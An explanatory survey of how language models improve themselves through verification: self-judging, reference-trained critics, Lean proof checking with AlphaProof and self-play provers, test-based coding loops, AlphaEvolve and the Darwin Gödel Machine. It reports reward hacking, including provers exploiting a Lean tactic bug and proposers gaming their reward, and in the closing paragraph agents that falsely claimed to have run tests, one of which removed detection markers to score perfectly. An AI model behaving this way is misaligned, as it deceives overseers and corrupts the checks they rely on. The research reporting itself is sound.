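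Reward accuracy above 50% doesn't by itself show that a model can judge its own work. A judge that approved everything would be right whenever the solution was right, so its accuracy would rise with the solve rate. The rising solve rate is stronger evidence, because if the judge approved everything, every sample would get the same score and the model would learn nothing from the update. The verdicts must therefore have been informative for at least a good part of the run.

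The dip also counts against He and colleagues' decision to class self-verification as an external reward, since a program's verdicts wouldn't have become less accurate during training. The puzzle itself provides the outside reference by stating the numbers and the target, so the model has every fact it needs to check an answer correctly. The reward didn't use an answer key. But the 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, and anyone choosing between them would need correct answers to find out which one worked.

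### Learning to judge from an answer key

Training a model to judge answers can also make it better at solving problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that models trained only to judge became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them.

At each step, the model answered a batch of mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers against a key. The team discarded problems on which every answer was wrong, because the model could learn little from them, and chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the rest. Without this balance, a model that is mostly right could score well by approving everything. The model then judged the solutions and earned a reward for each verdict that matched the key, but never for solving a problem. The table gives average results on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen2.5,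 after 1,000 steps of each kind of training.

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained to judge also wrote much shorter solutions. The team attributes this to their ability to recognise errors, which lets them correct mistakes midway and skip pointless rechecking. To test this, the team had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions, and the model trained to judge recovered from them more often than the others. Practising solving didn't improve judging. The 3B model judged another model's solutions correctly 59.8% of the time before training, 55.2% after practising solving and 65.7% after practising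 judging.

The main comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training helped. A separate test suggests that the gains were small for the 1.5B model. Its majority vote on MATH-500 was right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after practising solving and 55.2% after practising judging. If practising solving adds so little, matching it is a modest achievement, though the saving in tokens would still be useful.

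The trained judge did help choose among answers. Combining the 1.5B model's verdicts with its votes raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on a set of olympiad problems. For the untrained model, the same combination changed those scores by only 0.2 and −0.1 points, and it lowered accuracy on a third test by 3.6 points.

The training still relied on outside checking, since it used an answer key to mark every solution that the model learned to judge, as in ordinary RLVR. The experiment shows that using those marks to train judgement can be as productive as using them to train answers, and that it also gives the model a skill it can use when there is no key.

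### Proofs and human grades

Proofs are a harder and more interesting test of self-verification because they have no final number to compare with an answer key. He and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as further support for self-verification, although its method differs from theirs. The model writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so formal verifiers can't check them.

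DeepSeek trained a judge model to reproduce the grades of 1, 0.5 or 0 that mathematicians had given to model-written proofs. Because this judge could grade a bad proof correctly while citing faults that did not exist, DeepSeek trained another model, also on expert assessments, to check whether the reported faults were real. DeepSeek rewarded the proof-writing model for proofs that the judge graded highly and for grading its own proofs accurately. The model received a higher reward for acknowledging an error than for falsely claiming success.

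That last reward addressed a familiar problem, the writer's earlier tendency to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws in them. In later rounds, repeated automatic judging replaced new human grades, and the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, after extensive checking and rewriting. This is the most impressive result in favour of trained self-judgement, but it depended on experts to establish what counts as a valid proof and a real fault. It is therefore best described as human judgement that training has extended to many more proofs than people could grade.

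### Learning from reference solutions

Grades show a judge whether a solution is wrong, but a model revising its work also needs to know where the error is. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) starts from the observation that a model that can't find the error in its own solution often can when it also sees a correct one. In the bakery problem, a reference solution that converts 3 trays into 24 rolls makes the missing step obvious.

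In training, the model writes a solution to a hard problem. One copy of the model, the student, is given only the problem and the solution, and writes a critique made up of a verdict and comments. Another copy, the teacher, is also given the reference solution, and assigns probabilities to the words of the student's critique. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to write the comments it would have written with the reference solution. Training also rewards correct verdicts. Afterwards, the student critiques solutions without any reference, and the model that writes the solutions revises them in response to the comments for up to 20 rounds.

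Wu and Raghunathan tested this on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved either less than a fifth of the time or never. With an untrained judge, accuracy soon stopped improving, even as the solutions became more plausible and their scores rose. Blind spots shared by the solver and the judge can therefore undermine repeated revision even when no weights change. Training the judge roughly doubled final accuracy. Training that rewarded only correct verdicts helped only slightly, which suggests that the judge's comments matter. When the experimenters supplied perfect verdicts, an untrained judge's comments added 5.2 points on the less difficult group of problems, and the trained judge's comments added another 3.2.

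On the hardest group of science questions, the small model's accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0%, compared with 8.0% for a model about 30 times larger. The comparison favors the small model, which had up to 20 rounds of revision while the larger one had none. A more informative result is that, after training, a judge with 4 billion weights was competitive with an equally trained one with 8 billion, so good checking doesn't always require a model as large as the one that wrote the answer.

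During training, the teacher and student have the same weights, but the teacher also has a reference solution that neither of them produced. This makes its judgment less circular, because it is less likely to approve a misunderstanding that a correct solution contradicts. The teacher can still misread the reference, especially if the student's solution takes a different approach. Once the reference is gone, the verdict again depends entirely on the model's weights. The judge still needs outside help, but that help comes from the solved problems it learned from rather than from a check on each new answer.

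This trade-off is worthwhile if the judge's skill carries over to problems that nobody has solved. The experiments can't show whether it does, because accuracy can only be measured on problems with known answers. They do show that the skill extends to problems the model could hardly ever solve itself, so the training does more than reinforce answers the model already tends to give.

Wu and Raghunathan then froze the judge and trained the writer inside the revision loop. They took a model on which ordinary RLVR had stopped producing gains and rewarded it when its final revision was correct. They report that accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% on first attempts, made without the judge, and from 30.4% to 43.3% after 20 rounds. Further ordinary RLVR with the same amount of computation produced none of these gains.

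Another version, in which the model's own untrained verdicts guided the revisions, reached 29.8% on first attempts and 39.4% after 20 rounds. The training, as Wu and Raghunathan define it, still rewards the correctness of the final solution, which requires an answer key, although they present this version as using no oracle anywhere. The result shows that most of the first-attempt gain came from practising revision with a reliable reward at the end. The judge trained on reference solutions added another 1.4 points on first attempts and 3.9 after 20 rounds.

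### How much does the answer key still add?

Qi and colleagues removed all the outside anchors during the self-checked rounds, so their Knights and Knaves puzzles are a useful control. The averages given earlier for Gemma 3 4B combine puzzles of very different difficulty. The model trained only on puzzles about two or three people, so the larger puzzles test whether it learned anything that carries over to harder cases.

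| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One self-checked round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% |
| Three self-checked rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% |
| One round with the answer key | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% |
| One self-checked round, then one with the key | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% |
| Two self-checked rounds, then one with the key | 85.0% | 61.9% | 25.0% |

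Self-checking did carry over, nearly doubling accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people without any true labels. Most of that gain came in the first round. Two more rounds added only 2.2 points, while one round with the answer key added 12.7. A second self-checked round before using the key helped on smaller puzzles but apparently hurt on the largest, perhaps because the model was becoming too specialised in the small ones.

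The order mattered as well. In another set of runs, the first round used puzzles with two or three people and the second used four or five. Self-checking first and using the key second averaged 53.3%, the same as using the key in both rounds, but needed labels for only one. Using the key first and self-checking second gave 48.0% at best. Self-checking first therefore worked better on these puzzles, whereas Qi and colleagues suggest starting with high-quality supervision and letting the model refine itself afterwards. This is possibly because self-checking removes the easy errors without labels, and the key can then be used to correct errors the model can't detect.

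The model's judging also improved without labels. Before training, Gemma 3 4B approved 26 of 50 correct solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones, hardly better than guessing. After one round of self-checked training, it approved 31 correct solutions and only 9 wrong ones. Qi and colleagues stress how many correct solutions the judge rejects, but the fall in wrong approvals looks more important because it keeps errors out of the training data. The result contrasts with the mathematics experiments, in which training a model to solve problems did little to improve its judging. The test used only 100 solutions to the kind of puzzle the model had practised, so the result may not extend to larger puzzles.

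The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, gained almost nothing from self-checking, rising from 7.8% to 8.4% at best. With the answer key, it reached 12.5%. Revision requires even better judgement. In a sample of 100 solutions by the 4B model, one revision corrected 27 of 41 wrong answers but spoiled 12 of 59 right ones. At those rates, revision would no longer help a model that was already right about 76% of the time. For the 1B model, harmful changes were nearly as common as helpful ones.

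The 12B model is an encouraging exception: training on its own revisions brought it within a point of its score with the answer key. Self-checking raised Qwen2.5-7B only from 17.3% to 19.4%, whether or not the model revised its answers, while using the key raised it to 30.6%. When Gemma 3 4B trained on a set of mostly mathematical problems that included proofs and open questions, self-checking raised its MATH-500 score by only 1.6 points. Doubling the training pairs from 20,000 to 40,000 added little and sometimes made results worse.

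A larger model isn't automatically a dependable judge either. Gemma 3 27B judged 90% of puzzle solutions correctly with a general prompt and 68% with a prompt written for the puzzles. Qi and colleagues could tell which prompt was better only because they compared the verdicts with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the correct answers.

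## How far do proof checkers carry self-improvement?

Even the best trained judges depended on someone having already determined what was correct. A proof checker needs only a precise statement of the theorem, so it can confirm a proof of a theorem that no one has proved before.

### What Lean checks

This complete Lean theorem states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
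theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line gives the statement. The second assumes that P and Q are true and names that assumption `h`. The third proves the conclusion by pairing the second half of `h`, which proves Q, with the first half, which proves P.

The last two lines are tactics, commands that transform the current goal. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) use the same theorem in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* to explain that tactics build a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument. Lean treats the theorem as a type and its proof as an object of that type. Here the object is a function that takes a pair and returns it in reverse order. Lean's kernel, the core program that makes the final check, verifies that the term has the required type. If a model wrote `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`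 instead, it would supply a proof of P where the theorem requires a proof of Q, and Lean would reject the proof even if the model included a confident explanation alongside the code.

A proof system is sound if its rules never lead from true assumptions to a false conclusion. If Lean's rules are sound and the kernel applies them correctly, a wrong proof can't earn a reward, however the model produced it. This holds even if a tactic is faulty, because the kernel would reject any invalid term it built. In the earlier filtering formula, such a checker has $q=0$, so every proof it keeps is correct, even if the model finds only one valid proof in a million attempts.

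The guarantee covers only proofs that the kernel checks. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug in the `apply?` tactic could make Lean report success for a theorem that had never passed the normal kernel check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 prover, depended on this bug. Another tactic, `native_decide`, relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of False, from which any statement can be proved. The Lean community has released a stricter checking program that bans unsafe tactics and unapproved axioms.

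Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for a claim about every loophole, but rewarding an accidental exploit does make a model more likely to repeat it.

### Exact rules in Go and in mathematics

Board games had already shown how much a program can improve itself when exact rules determine who wins. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself and training on the results. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

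Two features of Go made learning through self-play easier than it would be in mathematics. Every game starts from the same empty board, so self-play produces all the positions the program needs. Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematics has no universal starting point, so a prover needs a large and varied supply of statements. A game of Go also has a winner even when both players play badly, whereas a weak prover may search for a long time without finding a proof.

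### AlphaProof

Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the approach to Lean in a system called AlphaProof. Its 3-billion-weight network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, so it didn't start from the rules alone. It then learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person used next.

A language model based on Gemini supplied the statements by translating about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some of the translations were wrong but still usable for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise claim. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean can check either kind of argument.

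At each state of a proof, the network suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, looks at the resulting states and concentrates on the most promising branches. Each tactic costs one point, and some tactics split a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs. The score of a state $s$ is then

$$G(s)=-1+\min_i G(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ are the goals left after the next tactic and a finished goal scores 0. If a split leaves one subgoal that takes three more tactics and another that takes seven, the score is −8. With five and five it would be −6, although the total number of tactics is the same. The rule therefore favours dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

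The network trains on the proofs and disproofs that the search finds, which improves its suggestions and estimates and lets it settle harder statements. This main phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

The final network could solve about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. This is good evidence that the loop did more than make the model more reliable at what it could already do. By contrast, Gemma's training on its own verdicts had hardly changed its pass@32.

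When search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof generates variants of it, such as simplifications and generalisations, and runs the same training loop on them. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Zuo and colleagues use the same name for training on majority votes, but in AlphaProof Lean checks every proof, so the model doesn't judge its own answers.

The table shows how the results changed with the average computation spent on each problem. The miniF2F problems come from school competitions and the Putnam problems from a university competition. The IMO set leaves out geometry.

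| Method | Computation per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even with two minutes on one chip, AlphaProof was far ahead of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. Increasing the computation 1,000-fold, from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days, added about 15 percentage points on the IMO problems and 17 on the Putnam ones. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems in the IMO set and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

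At the 2024 olympiad, a version of AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. For each, it trained on variants of the problem for two to three days, far longer than contestants get. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal.

Some of the olympiad problems ask for an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. A sound checker makes this kind of guessing safe, because a wrong guess wastes computation but can't be accepted.

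### When no attempt succeeds

A proof checker gives an exact verdict, but it doesn't measure how close a failed proof came to working. If every attempt at a theorem fails, all of them get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. With eight attempts per round, it would make 1,600 attempts in 200 rounds and have only about a 15% chance of finding at least one proof.

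Bailey, Wen and colleagues ran into this problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), when they trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 3,323 Lean problems. Their best ordinary reinforcement learning run never solved 1,346 of them, or about 40%.

Easier problems can bridge the gap, and AlphaProof used variants for this purpose. In self-play theorem proving, the model also learns to invent such problems. A proposer writes conjectures and a solver tries to prove them. Earlier versions differed mainly in where the conjectures came from. STP, a 2025 method, based them on theorems the solver had already proved, while a 2024 system started with only axioms.

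Lean is especially well suited to self-play because it can check any proposed proof of a conjecture stated in it. R-Zero, by contrast, has to settle the answers to its invented questions by majority vote, so a decline in accuracy could come from bad questions or from wrong votes. Lean needs no vote, so any remaining trouble with the invented problems comes from the problems themselves.

### Problems that satisfy the proposer's reward

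A proposer needs a reward of its own, and most methods base it on how often the solver succeeds. In R-Zero, as Wang and colleagues set it out, the main part of the reward is

$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

where $p$ is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. This formula produces the peak at 50% mentioned earlier, but many near-copies of one question can all score well, so R-Zero subtracts a penalty for repetition.

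Bailey and colleagues argue that rewards based on the solver's success explain why long self-play runs level off, because the proposer learns to write problems of the right difficulty that teach the solver nothing useful. In their own method, the proposer sees a problem that the solver has not yet solved and writes a simpler, related one. The solver tries it eight times. If $s$ is the share of successful attempts, the proposer's reward is

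$$(1-s)\,\rho,$$

except that it is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the round. The factor $\rho$, between 0 and 1, comes from a third role, the guide, which scores how relevant the new problem is to the unsolved one and how clearly the proposer has stated it. A problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875 if the guide gives it full marks, and nothing if the guide gives it zero.

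When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer gradually began to write problems with long conclusions of the form "A or B or C". More than 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions of this form, compared with less than 10% of the original set, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver proved many more of the proposer's problems than it had with the guide, but fewer of the original ones. The conjectures were provable and the proofs were valid, but Lean cannot check whether a theorem is worth proving.

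This experiment shows that proposers can exploit their reward, but it doesn't show that this is the main cause of the plateau. Curves fitted to the results predict that the full method would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems, and the version without a guide 65.5%. The 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which the estimates varied when the team dropped some of the data. Showing the proposer an unsolved problem seems to have mattered more. With neither the unsolved problem nor the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which solved about 60%.

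Keeping the proposer fixed prevents it from learning to exploit its reward. This approach beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than training the proposer without a guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that the fixed proposer wrote. Under one common training rule, the solver's attempts became so uniform that it solved each problem either every time or never, which left the proposer with no reward to learn from. Wang and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Pu and colleagues, which found that the rule for admitting generated problems to training matters more for stability than the design of the reward.

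After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with four tries at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had trained on those same problems for about 200 rounds, with eight tries at each per round, and was credited with every problem it had ever solved. A better sign of progress is that it solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, although it used twice as many attempts. These were new proofs, which the model couldn't have copied from an answer key.

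The guide is a frozen model with a scoring prompt that the researchers revised by hand after reading the problems it let through. The loop therefore uses a formal verifier to check proofs and a much weaker judge to choose problems. Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kinds of stepping-stone problems that help will change as the solver improves.

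They also used a simple form of proving, in which the model writes a whole proof at once. They say the strongest provers now combine a model with elaborate search and agent programs. Self-play could train those provers too, but the study did not test this.

### Proving the wrong statement

In the bakery problem, a model might mistake 3 trays for 3 rolls and translate the question into Lean as the claim that 12 × 8 − 3 = 93. Lean would accept a proof of this claim because the arithmetic is correct, and the model made its mistake before Lean checked anything.

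Subtler mistranslations come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. A statement that looks right to a mathematician can therefore mean something else in Lean. In CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, one formal statement required that no number smaller than N be a period of a sequence. But 0 counted as a period of every sequence, so the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics.

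Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their checking programs produced 4,833 findings, and 398 of them came with proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Most of the rest are warnings, for instance that a formula might divide by zero. The figures don't give an error rate, because the audit covered 13 versions of the five collections, including seven of miniF2F, and counted the same fault each time it appeared. More than half of the proven faults were in ProverBench, a collection of only 325 problems. Nearly all of the proven faults in ProverBench seem to involve axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, so a solver might be able to cite them instead of proving anything.

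Faulty problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 impossible problems by hand and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected problems and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Some statements in ProofNet, a collection of university-level problems, were weaker than intended and therefore easier to prove. Correcting them lowered the scores.

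A wrong translation is often harmless in training. AlphaProof could learn as much about proving from a mistranslated statement as from a faithful one, provided the statement wasn't trivial. The translation matters more when somebody wants the answer to the original question, or when the reward is supposed to depend on that answer. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved problem 124 in a public database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, but the version it proved was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

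Automatic translation of problems into formal statements is still unreliable. DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that AlphaProof's translator succeeded on the first attempt 60% of the time. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 automatically translated problems, used GPT-5 mini to remove those that a faulty translation had made impossible to prove, and trained on the remaining 3,323. Some of the problems that no method solved may be impossible ones that the filter missed.

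A completed proof filters out some bad translations, but not all of them. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a precision of 84.5% for a method that adds a Lean check to majority voting by translating the proposed answers and then trying to prove them. About 15 of every 100 answers it accepts are wrong, even though the kernel accepts no invalid proofs. If half the proposed answers were right, the method was about 5.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. That ratio would be good for a model judging its own answers, but it is far below what Lean achieves when the statement is translated correctly, since it then accepts no wrong answers.

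Language models can help look for mistranslations, but mostly as a first screen, and people still have to settle the doubtful cases. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to compare informal problems with their Lean versions, it caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It was better at noticing a missing condition than at judging whether a complicated translation had kept the original meaning.

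A formal statement may be a few lines long when its proof runs to pages, so a careful reader can check those few lines and leave the proof to the kernel. Hubert and colleagues relied on this at the 2024 olympiad, where experts translated AlphaProof's five problems into Lean by hand. This works well for competition problems, whose concepts are already in Lean's main library of mathematics. But research often needs new definitions, and somebody has to check that those also mean what they should.

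## How far do tests and measured scores carry self-improvement?

Most software has no formal statement that a proof checker could verify, so programmers run it on examples and compare the results with what they expected. This works for almost any program but covers only the inputs they tried.

The following function should calculate how many rolls a bakery has left:

```
def rolls_left(trays, rolls_per_tray, trays_sold):
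    return trays * rolls_per_tray - trays_sold * 8
```

Suppose the tests are `rolls_left(12, 8, 3) == 72`, `rolls_left(5, 8, 5) == 0` and `rolls_left(10, 8, 0) == 80`. The function passes all three but is still wrong. For 10 trays of 6 rolls with 2 trays sold, it returns 44 instead of 48, because the code uses 8 where it should use the tray size. Every test uses trays of 8, so more tests with trays of 8 wouldn't find the mistake.

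A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one. If the expected value is right, a single wrong result proves that the program is faulty. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, İşcan therefore treats a program as a conjecture and a failed test as a counterexample (*Falsification, Not Exposure*, 2026). In İşcan's experiments with small code models, fresh attempts passed the public tests in 42 cases, but only 26 of those cases produced a program that also passed a hidden set of tests.

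Other evaluators measure how good a program is, for example how fast it runs. A timer can show that a program has become 2% faster, whereas Lean rejects all failed proofs alike. A self-improvement loop can build on these small gains long before it finds anything impressive.

### The test report and the extra attempt

When a program fails a test, a coding agent usually reads the report and tries to fix the fault. Trying again also raises the chance of success, even if the report doesn't help. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used a placebo to separate the effect of the report from the effect of retrying. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote programs for 378 Python problems and retried the ones they failed up to eight times. The retry prompts differed only in what followed the original problem.

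| Added to the problem before each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First attempt, no retries) | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output and a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

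The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher than on its first attempt when it was shown test output, but another 6.1 points higher when it was simply given the problem again. Test output made no statistically detectable difference at any model size compared with only telling the model that its program was wrong.

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. Models shown their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% when they started afresh. Solved programs from other problems did no harm, so a longer prompt can't be the whole explanation. The bare notice lowered a weak DeepSeek model's score by 13.8 points and the 7B Qwen model's by only 1.9. Stronger models may therefore do no worse when shown their mistakes, but all six configurations in that comparison used models with 7 billion weights or fewer.

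Starting afresh still relied on the tests, because in every condition the loop stopped when a program passed, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed. The study therefore suggests that most of the benefit came from the pass/fail result and that the explanation added little.

İşcan found more value in the explanation, using even smaller models and only problems on which eight earlier samples had all failed the public tests. The study covered 290 combinations of problem and model, with four new attempts at each. Fresh attempts solved 26. Showing the model its failed program reduced that to 8, and adding up to six failed test results brought it back to 26. Replacing the test results with the same number of generic tips gave 11. The information in the test results helped, but only enough to offset the harm of showing the failed program. Even this is uncertain, because generic tips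 did better than real results in a separate sample of 60 combinations.

Feedback can help much more when it comes from a model that can identify the error. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 1 billion to 120 billion weights. On Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, models that retried without comments solved 52.8% of the problems within ten attempts. They solved 57.0% with their own comments and 68.7% with comments from the most helpful model. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best commentator for each model after seeing the results. The models that retried without comments could also see their earlier attempts, which may have anchored them to those attempts and lowered their score, so fresh attempts would have been a stricter comparison.

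A failed test also rarely shows which line caused the failure. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey describes FLARE, a system in which a small diagnostic model predicts which lines are likely faulty before the main model revises the program. All of these methods improve the program at hand without changing the model.

### Training on programs that run

RLVR makes the improvement last. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for code, in which a machine compiles each program and runs tests on it to set the reward. The faulty bakery function would earn the full reward, so training would make the same shortcut more likely.

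This kind of training makes the model better at programming. People still choose the problems, write the tests and set the update rule, so the next round of training is no better designed than the last.

In Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, the model also chooses the problems. One model acts as both proposer and solver, and a Python interpreter checks its work in both roles. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to find the output. It rejects programs that crash or give different outputs when rerun. The solver then has to work out the output, the input or the program, whichever is missing.

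Suppose a program squares a number, so the input −3 gives the output 9. A solver asked for the input may answer 3, and the interpreter will accept it because 3 squared is also 9. A solver asked for the program sees some examples of inputs and outputs, and the interpreter runs its program on others. Those other examples can miss a fault, as the bakery tests did. But the interpreter, like Lean, checks every answer without a majority vote.

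If $\bar s$ is the solver's average success rate on a problem, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{propose}}=\begin{cases}1-\bar s & \text{if } 0<\bar s<1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This resembles the reward that Bailey and colleagues used for Lean conjectures, but it omits the guide's relevance score, so a tedious puzzle can receive as much reward as an instructive one.

After practising only on small programs, a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters gained an average of about 5 points on programming tests and about 15 on mathematics tests. The mathematics gain is striking, though some Qwen models have improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards.

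Absolute Zero changes part of its own training method, because the proposer adjusts the problems to the solver. But the test scores measure only the solver. To test the method directly, researchers could pair the trained proposer with a new solver and check whether that solver learns faster than one paired with an untrained proposer.

### Searching for better programs

A system can improve its results without changing its language model by storing the programs the model writes and building on the best ones. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, did this for mathematical problems where a program can score an answer. One was the cap set problem, where the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, without any three lying on a line. Lines that wrap around the edges count. FunSearch prompted a language model with a few high-scoring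 programs, and the model wrote a new one. An evaluator ran the program, checked for lines and counted the points. FunSearch stored the valid programs, which could then appear in later prompts. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and could edit much larger programs. A person provides a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The system shows earlier programs from its database to Gemini models, which propose edits. It runs each edited program, starting with tests that take little compute so that bad candidates fail early, and stores the results. Later prompts draw on both high-scoring programs and programs that differ from them, so that the search doesn't get stuck on variations of one idea.

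Google used some of the results in its own computing. It reported that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up matrix multiplications, which made an important part of Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so when it cut Gemini's training time, it made its own successors faster to train. This is a limited kind of self-improvement. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1% each, and a Gemini that trains faster isn't necessarily better at proposing programs. AlphaEvolve mainly improved Google's software, while people designed the search and wrote its evaluation functions.

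In 2026, a system called A-Evolve-Training experimented with ways to train a language model with 30 billion weights. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the system tried different training techniques over four rounds and used the results to change its approach to later experiments. This comes closer to improving the method, although the gains were modest. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that computer systems have refined themselves in response to feedback for decades. He thinks it is much harder for a system to do, by itself, the research needed to build a more powerful successor.

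### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this kind of search to the programming agent itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reason that changing an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself.

The search starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent can rewrite its own prompts, tools and working procedures. In these experiments, it couldn't change the model's weights or the outer program that stores the agents and selects which one to modify next.

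That outer program favours agents that score well and have few descendants, but every agent in the archive has some chance of selection. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent. The new agent must run and still be able to edit code. It first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and the stronger agents go on to larger sets. Mediocre agents stay in the archive too, because one of their features may be useful later.

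After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The discovered features included better editing tools and ways to manage long inputs, and they also helped with other models and benchmarks. Picking the best of 80 measured agents tends to overstate the chosen agent's ability, but this probably explains little of the 30-point gain. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

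Zhang and colleagues tested whether the method itself had improved by running a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. The full system did better, which suggests that the modified agents had become better at making further modifications. This is more direct evidence of an improving method than anything from AlphaEvolve or Absolute Zero. A version that had no archive and always built on the latest agent also did worse.

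An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to interfere with the evidence about its performance. After some agents claimed to have run tests that they never ran, researchers asked the system to stop this behavior. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect the false claims.

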